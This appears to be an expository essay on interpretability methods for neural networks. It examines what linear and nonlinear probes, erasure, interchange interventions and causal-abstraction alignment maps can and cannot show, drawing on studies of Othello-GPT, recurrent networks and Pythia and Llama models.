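Garg also measured how accurately the board could be predicted without replaying any flips. A model given only who had placed each piece and how long ago predicted the colour of 80% of squares correctly. The linear colour probe did worse, so its score is not evidence that the network had computed the flips. For ownership, the corresponding model reached 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%, and only the flips can explain that gap.

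In Garg's experiment, the nonlinear probe probably scored lower on colour because it had only about 4,700 positions to learn from. The linear ownership probe reached 98.6% with the same positions, so colour takes more examples to learn as well as a stronger probe. This fits the idea that the probe has to learn to compute the product.

Colour is not explicit in Othello-GPT's hidden state, as the linear probes of 2022 indicated. It is implicit in Dennett's sense, because it follows from two variables that are explicit. But a researcher who treated linear readability as necessary for computation would have wrongly concluded that the network did not track the board. The nonlinear probes detected the board, but their success misled Li and colleagues into describing its format as "nonlinear in an essential way".

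When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds only on the trained network, it makes sense to look for a different variable, though it may be hard to find. Othello had one obvious alternative to try, but a researcher studying a language model may have no idea what the network uses instead of the variable she has in mind. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

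Linear probes can also miss a second copy of a variable they have already found. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a linear ownership probe at the fifth layer, erased the directions it used from the hidden states, and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they took to confirm that the network has only one representation of the board. At most, this rules out a second linear copy. The 33% is strange, because always answering "empty" would score about 47%, unless the test weighted the three labels equally.

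A successful linear probe also doesn't show how the parts of the board are related. An ordinary probe has three directions for each of the 64 squares, and nothing links the directions for neighbouring squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts: a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each label, and a matrix $B$ that is a linear function of the hidden state. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is $r_s^\top B f_c$. The score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so this is a constrained linear probe. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe.

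That comparison makes the shared structure look larger than it is. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an ordinary probe needs only two directions per square, or 65,536 weights. The real saving is therefore about 14%.

### Codes that use size

Relabelling made the Othello board linearly readable, but it has not done so for a code that Csordás, Manning and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They used GRUs, which read one token at a time and have gates that control how much of each token enters a single hidden state. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, so the hidden state at the end of reading had to contain the whole sequence.

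The smallest networks store each symbol along the same direction wherever it appears, and mark its position by size. A decimal number works similarly. Suppose one activation stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as 4.72. No scaling or shifting of the activation isolates the 7, because 4.72 and 5.72 have the same second digit while 4.72 and 4.82 do not. Reading the 7 requires identifying the 4, subtracting it, multiplying by ten and taking the new first digit. The GRU similarly outputs the largest symbol, receives it back as its next input, and removes it from the hidden state, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and his co-authors call these hidden states onion representations.

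They tested for a linear code by searching for a separate subspace for each position and replacing its contents with those from another sequence. To test for an onion code, they added the difference between the vectors for a new symbol and an old one, scaled according to position. An edit succeeded if the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Number of activations | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
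|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success of linear edit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Success of onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The middle-sized networks had a partly linear code for pairs of neighbouring symbols. A linear edit of these pairs succeeded 54% of the time in the network with 128 activations and 97% in the one with 256, but only 1% in the two smallest networks. The onion edit worked in every network, including large ones that store each position in its own subspace, so its success does not show which code a network uses. For the small networks, the failure of the linear edits is better evidence of which code they use.

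The probe results are consistent with this. With 64 activations, neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe that predicted all the symbols at once could recover the sequence from the hidden state. A probe designed to remove the symbols one by one recovered them with about 98% accuracy. A standard nonlinear probe can therefore also miss information if extracting it takes several steps in the right order.

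These networks only store symbols they have received, so they are poor examples of computing something new. But they repeat the sequence almost perfectly, which refutes the idea that a network can only use what a linear probe can read. The output layer is itself a linear classifier, so each symbol must be linearly readable by the time the network produces it. A linear probe applied earlier misses symbols that the network has stored but not yet made linearly readable.

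Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion codes suit only sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order. Small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs used linear codes instead, and the study included no transformers. The result is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but it gives little evidence of how common onion codes are in large models.

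### Variables on a circle

A variable can also be linearly readable under one description and not under another. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Number the days from 0 to 6 and give day $d$ the angle $\theta = 2\pi d/7$. Suppose that two activations hold $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A linear classifier can identify the day exactly, by giving day $k$ the score

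$$\cos\theta_k \cos\theta + \sin\theta_k \sin\theta = \cos(\theta - \theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle of day $k$. This is a weighted sum of the two activations with fixed weights, and it is highest when $k$ is the correct day. But a linear regression that tries to predict the number $d$ does badly, because the numbers jump from 6 back to 0 while the circle carries on smoothly. Its best $R^2$ is about 0.66. It predicts 2 for day 0 and 4 for day 6.

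The circle also makes some calculations easy and others hard for a linear reader. Moving forward by a fixed number of days is a rotation, and the new cosine and sine are weighted sums of the old ones. If the number of days to add is itself a variable $\varphi$ stored on another circle, then

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

and a linear reader cannot form the products. So a linear probe can read Thursday, and the day three days after Thursday, but it can't add two days that both vary.

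Whether to call this a linear code depends on the definition. Csordás and colleagues note that Joshua Engels and co-authors challenged the claim that every feature has a single direction by showing in 2024 that some features need more than one dimension. Chris Olah replied that the claim about directions matters more than the claim about one dimension.

Nanda and colleagues raise a similar problem with an imaginary model of physics in which one neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity that Newton's law of gravity uses. A linear probe can read the squared distance but not the distance, and they leave open which of the two is the natural variable. If a researcher can choose any function of a variable as the probe's target, she can make many codes count as linear. To make the claim testable, she has to state the function before training the probe, or at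 least test it on something new, as researchers did when they looked for ownership in other Othello networks.

### Networks that only copy

In the Othello experiments, the nonlinear probe's success was evidence that the network had computed the variable. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) shows that such success can also be misleading, using networks that estimate a quantity from noisy evidence. Earlier work had suggested that these networks come to represent the whole posterior, the probability of every possible value given the evidence, even though they only have to output a single estimate.

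One of Kalburge and Lengyel's tasks resembles the adding network. Two groups of 50 simulated neurons each respond noisily to a different stimulus, and a network with 200 hidden units has to estimate the sum of the two stimuli. They compared trained networks with a "copycat", whose hidden layer copies the input, and with a benchmark whose hidden layer they built to hold the correct posterior in a linearly readable form. They trained a nonlinear probe and a linear probe to predict the posterior from each hidden layer, and another nonlinear probe to reconstruct the input.

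The nonlinear probe could predict the posterior well from both the trained networks and the copycat. The inputs were about as easy to reconstruct from most of the trained networks as from the copycat. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for crediting a hidden layer with a computation that a probe could do from a copy of the input.

In the task where both groups of neurons responded to the same stimulus, a linear probe could read the posterior even from the copycat, so the probe's success was uninformative. In the sum task, the trained network's posterior was easier to read linearly than the copycat's and harder than the benchmark's, but training did not significantly change the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. In a third task, recurrent networks tracked a changing quantity accurately, but there was little sign of a linearly readable posterior.

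Each network produces its estimate with a single linear output neuron, so the estimate is linearly readable from the last hidden layer by design. The task never required the rest of the posterior. The linear probe may therefore have failed because the networks never computed the full posterior, and the nonlinear probe may have computed it from their activations. Its success is not enough to conclude that the networks computed the posterior in a nonlinear form.

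A linear probe also failed on Othello-GPT where a nonlinear one succeeded, but that network did represent the board. The comparison networks distinguish the two cases, because nonlinear probes could recover the posterior from a copycat network but could not recover the board from an untrained Othello-GPT.

Kalburge and Lengyel propose a strict test, in which a network represents the posterior only if a probe can recover the posterior and cannot recover the inputs. This seems too demanding as a test of whether a network computed something, because an adding network that kept the two digits alongside their sum would fail it. They also describe a weaker condition, which lets the network keep its inputs as long as the posterior has its own linearly readable subspace. The weaker condition suits decoder-only transformers better. Othello-GPT's hidden states almost certainly preserve the list of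 moves, so it would not count as representing the board under the strict test with an unlimited probe.

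## Readable information and information the network uses

A probe reads a network's hidden states without involving the layers after them. Many researchers have therefore concluded that probing cannot establish what a network uses, and that this requires changing a variable inside the network and observing the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, accept that interventions promised to overcome the limits of probing, but show that interventions face the problem of probe strength too.

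### Erasing a variable

The simplest intervention deletes something. Suppose a linear probe reads a variable along the direction $w$, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along $w$ gives

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and $w \cdot h'$ is then 0 for every input. The remaining layers run on $h'$ in place of $h$. If the output gets worse, something along $w$ mattered.

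Suppose the adding network has a layer with three activations, which hold the digits $a$ and $b$ and their total $t$. Later layers don't use $t$. A probe can read the total perfectly from $t$, but setting $t$ to zero doesn't change the output. Setting $a$ to zero makes the network output $b$, which is correct only if $a$ was already 0.

One deletion may not remove a variable. Here, for example, the total is still readable as $a + b$. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the step on BERT. For properties such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained, until linear probes did no better than guessing. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and removed the same number of random directions as a control. How well a probe could read a property did not predict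 how much removing it worsened BERT's word predictions.

Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by changing the training data instead. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense could not help. Probes could still read the property from the trained models, even when it varied as random noise. Much of the readability came from the word vectors the models started with.

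Both studies are now dated, and later tests try to avoid the weaknesses of erasure. Erasing what a probe for 45 parts of speech finds can remove as many as 45 directions in each round, so the hidden state may lose a good deal besides grammar. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. For example, the exclusive or of two stored bits would survive, and the next MLP could still compute it. Setting an activation to 0 may not delete information either, since in the adding network an activation of 0 represents the digit 0 rather than the absence of a digit.

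### Swapping a variable between inputs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as fixing part of a system to the value it would take on a different input. For example, a researcher runs a network on a base input, 3 + 4, and a source input, 5 + 1. She then reruns the base input, replacing its activation for the first digit with the source's. If the later layers use that activation as the first digit, the output should be 5 + 4 = 9. Copying in the source's value of $t$ instead would leave the output at 7, because no later layer uses $t$.

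A swap is more informative than a deletion because it should produce a particular new answer, whereas many kinds of damage can make a network perform worse. A swap can also make an activation misrepresent the input. After the swap, the activation stands for a 5 although the image shows a 3, which causes the wrong output. Geiger and colleagues require a representation to be able to misrepresent something, as well as to carry information that the system uses.

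A successful swap shows that a network uses a variable, but not that the network computed it. For example, swapping the total works at every layer of the network that receives the total as an extra input and copies it to the output, even though no layer has added anything. A researcher could detect the copying by feeding in a wrong total, which a network that did the addition itself would ignore. A swap with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable or compensate elsewhere for the change.

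### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the swap from one variable to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, assigns a part of the network to each variable, and makes the same swaps in both. If the network's answer always changes the same way the algorithm's does, she says the network implements the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues use a task from research on animal cognition. Given two pairs of objects, the subject judges whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. The proposed algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, and then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$. A small network, adapted from theirs, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1 and computes

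$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The first pair matches exactly when $h_1 = h_2$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ together represent $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ together represent $B_2$. The later layers output $|(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$, where 0 means the relations match.

Let the base be $(1,1,0,1)$, in which only the first pair matches. The four activations are $(0,0,0,1)$ and the output is 1, "no". Let the source be $(1,0,0,0)$. Its first pair differs, so $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. Copying those two values into the base gives $(1,0,0,1)$ and an output of 0, "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer, because with the source's $B_1$ both pairs count as different. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, and here it is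 100%.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers therefore put the hidden state through an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that turns it into the same number of new variables, and swap those. If $\phi(h) = (u, v)$ and $u$ is the part under test, the altered state is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(u_{\text{source}},\, v_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The network then continues computing from $h'$. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, trains $\phi$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's, then tests it on held-out inputs. On a network trained for the two-pairs task, researchers found no match between groups of neurons and the algorithm, but they found one after just rotating the hidden state.

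Whether swaps succeed can depend on which alignment maps the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task that computes $d_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $d_2$, the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. It outputs $d_2$ and never uses $d_1$, so swapping $d_1$ doesn't change the output. But an alignment map can keep $d_1$ and replace $d_2$ with a variable that is 1 when $d_1 = d_2$ and 0 otherwise, which equals $B_2$. If the researcher then swaps $d_1$ and converts back, $d_2$ becomes 1 exactly when the new $d_1$ equals $B_2$, as the algorithm requires. Every swap now succeeds, even though $d_1$ has no effect in the circuit, because the map does the last comparison.

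A linear map could not have done this. If base and source agree on $d_2$ but $d_1$ goes from 0 to 1, a linear map would shift $d_2$ by the same amount whatever its value. Under the algorithm, $d_2$ must rise when it is 0 and fall when it is 1.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that the trick works in general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
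2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, an alignment map exists that matches the network perfectly to any algorithm for the task, for every swap between real inputs.

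The proof builds the map in two parts. Real inputs produce only countably many hidden states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each state a different number on every new variable. Any single new variable then identifies the whole input. After a swap, one variable identifies the source and a spare one identifies the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer. Real inputs never produce this combination, so the map can be defined to send it back to any hidden state that makes the network give the right answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

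The network contributes very little to this match beyond retaining its input and being able to produce every answer. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to rank some words first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof shows that a map exists, but not whether training would find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power on the two-pairs task, using a three-layer network that solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy for algorithms that compute one or both pair relations fell substantially at the third layer, as in earlier work. With a ten-layer invertible network as a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most powerful maps still exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. For a third algorithm,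 which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, every map stayed near 50%. The hidden states seemed to identify the first object, and extra experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small to use that information.

The experiments also included Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names recur. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

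The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before, during and after that point. One- and two-layer maps reached 100% only once the model was partly trained. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps makes the test miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but allowing any map makes the test uninformative. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the variables are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. The Pythia curves inclined them towards linear representation, but they could not justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which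 suggests that even these maps had learned some of the task.

### How far the analogy with probing goes

The theorem closely resembles the argument that a strong probe measures only mutual information. Both depend on hidden states that preserve the input, and both imply that an unrestricted tool succeeds even on networks that have computed nothing of interest. Tiago Pimentel, who led the 2020 work on mutual information, also supervised the work on the theorem.

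A stronger probe gives a better estimate of mutual information, but a stronger alignment map doesn't approach any corresponding quantity. It matches more algorithms, including ones that contradict each other about the intermediate steps, without getting closer to the right one.

The other difference is that a probe only reads the hidden state, whereas an alignment map also sets the hidden state from which the network continues. The proof relies on the freedom to choose that state, so the theorem needs assumptions about the later layers that the mutual-information argument does not need.

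The analogy is even looser in experiments. Nonlinear probes could not recover the Othello board from an untrained network, but nonlinear maps matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models. This may only be because the order of two names is much simpler than a board after dozens of flips. The remedy is still similar in both cases, since causal abstraction, like the usable information that Hewitt and colleagues measured, can be defined relative to a stated family of functions.

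### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a linear map can still read information that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Adding a neuron that is $-1$ for masculine subjects and $+1$ for feminine ones, with no outgoing weights, makes gender linearly readable without changing the model's behavior.

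Let $g$ be the new neuron, with value $-1$ for masculine sentences and $+1$ for feminine ones, and let $n$ be the activation that sets the verb, with "are" when $n$ is positive. After a singular subject, $n = -1$. The map $\phi(g, n) = (g,\, n - g)$ is linear and invertible, and it sends a masculine singular sentence from $(-1, -1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. Swapping in the feminine value changes the first entry to $+1$. Adding the entries to recover $n$ then gives $(g, n) = (1, 1)$, so the model now writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if gender controlled the number of the verb. The map has combined a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with one that only affects the output, and the paper calls this combination a parasite feature.

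The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along one direction, relative to the spread within each group and the distance needed to steer the output. A stricter version holds for rotations. In the experiments, each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions. These maps produced the false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B.

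That link is implausible, since the unaltered model doesn't write "are" after "the woman". The second experiment is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that it might use a carry variable. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly stronger maps found one at layer 20 that passed this test well. Within the two dimensions it used, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular one moved the answer up or down by ten.

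Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny compared with the drop expected from losing the carry, which 45% of sums need if all digits are equally common. The result is strong but not conclusive evidence against the variable, because the model might have compensated for the deletion, as language models sometimes do.

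When the same kind of map was trained on real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, reading and steering shared a direction, because singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, in which the reading direction has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* avoids that objection by asking whether the two directions are causally related in the model, although it concedes that "causally independent" is hard to define for a neural network.

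### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues separate six claims that a researcher might make about a feature, meaning a variable that a network represents.

| Level | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated predictor that doesn't use the hidden state | Any probe that beats its baseline |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated class recovers the feature to within a set error | A linear probe, for the linear class |
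| L3, identification | The feature's own direction is known, up to sign and scale | Recovery of the directions that generated the hidden states |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the hidden state with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | Running the network on the reconstruction |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Erasure or swapping, with a check on the pathway |
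| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts interventions and behaviour to which it was not fitted | New kinds of test |

Shi and colleagues put probes near the bottom of their levels and interventions near the top, but they warn that a level does not always imply the one below it. The levels correspond only roughly to those of Baker and colleagues, with L1 close to information, L2 to usability and L5 to use.

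A linear probe fits most naturally at L2, and when it fails there, a nonlinear reader may still recover the feature. Suppose two features are independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and a single activation holds $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear reader explains half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. Reading $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ is wrong only when both features are 1, and explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance of each, which is about 95% when $p$ is 0.05.

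A successful linear probe does not reach L3 either. With the digits stored as $x_1 = a + 2b$ and $x_2 = a - b$, the probe for $a$ has weights $(1/3, 2/3)$, but raising $a$ by 1 moves the hidden state by $(1, 1)$. Adding the probe's weights to the hidden state raises $a$ by 5/9 and also lowers $b$ by 1/9. An intervention that uses a probe's direction can therefore change variables the probe does not read.

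The parasitic carry shows why L5 mentions the pathway. Swapping this carry changes the answer as predicted, but by a route that the model does not seem to use when it adds. A high score on swaps therefore supports L5 but is not enough to establish it.

### Other ways to restrict the map

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so a natural response is to require that the map generalize. Constructing the map in the proof requires detailed knowledge of the network and every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. When they trained maps for the name task on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction. An account that predicts what happens with new names has some claim to L6, but one that works only on the training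 names may have memorized them.

Requiring a map to generalize to new names or words is a good test for memorised matches but a weaker one for parasitic maps. The nonlinear maps generalized to held-out inputs built from familiar names, so an ordinary test set is not demanding enough. The parasitic maps also passed on held-out prompts, and they may well transfer to new words because they exploit a stable geometric relation between two directions. Exposing them required deleting the supposed variable and checking whether the model still performed its ordinary task.

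Limiting complexity instead of requiring linearity would let a researcher include simple nonlinear codes. She could report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy and compare trained with untrained networks. In the Pythia experiment, for example, a map with eight layers suffices at the start of training, and one or two layers suffice later. But the dispute over Pareto curves and description length applies here too, because someone still has to choose the measure of complexity and the cut-off. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information, since the parasitic carry needed only a two-by-two linear change on top of a rotation.

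Geiger and colleagues leave the class of maps open and say the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. In August 2025 they noted that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, which favours linear maps as a working assumption. But the evidence is one-sided, because most of the searches they cite looked only for linear structure.
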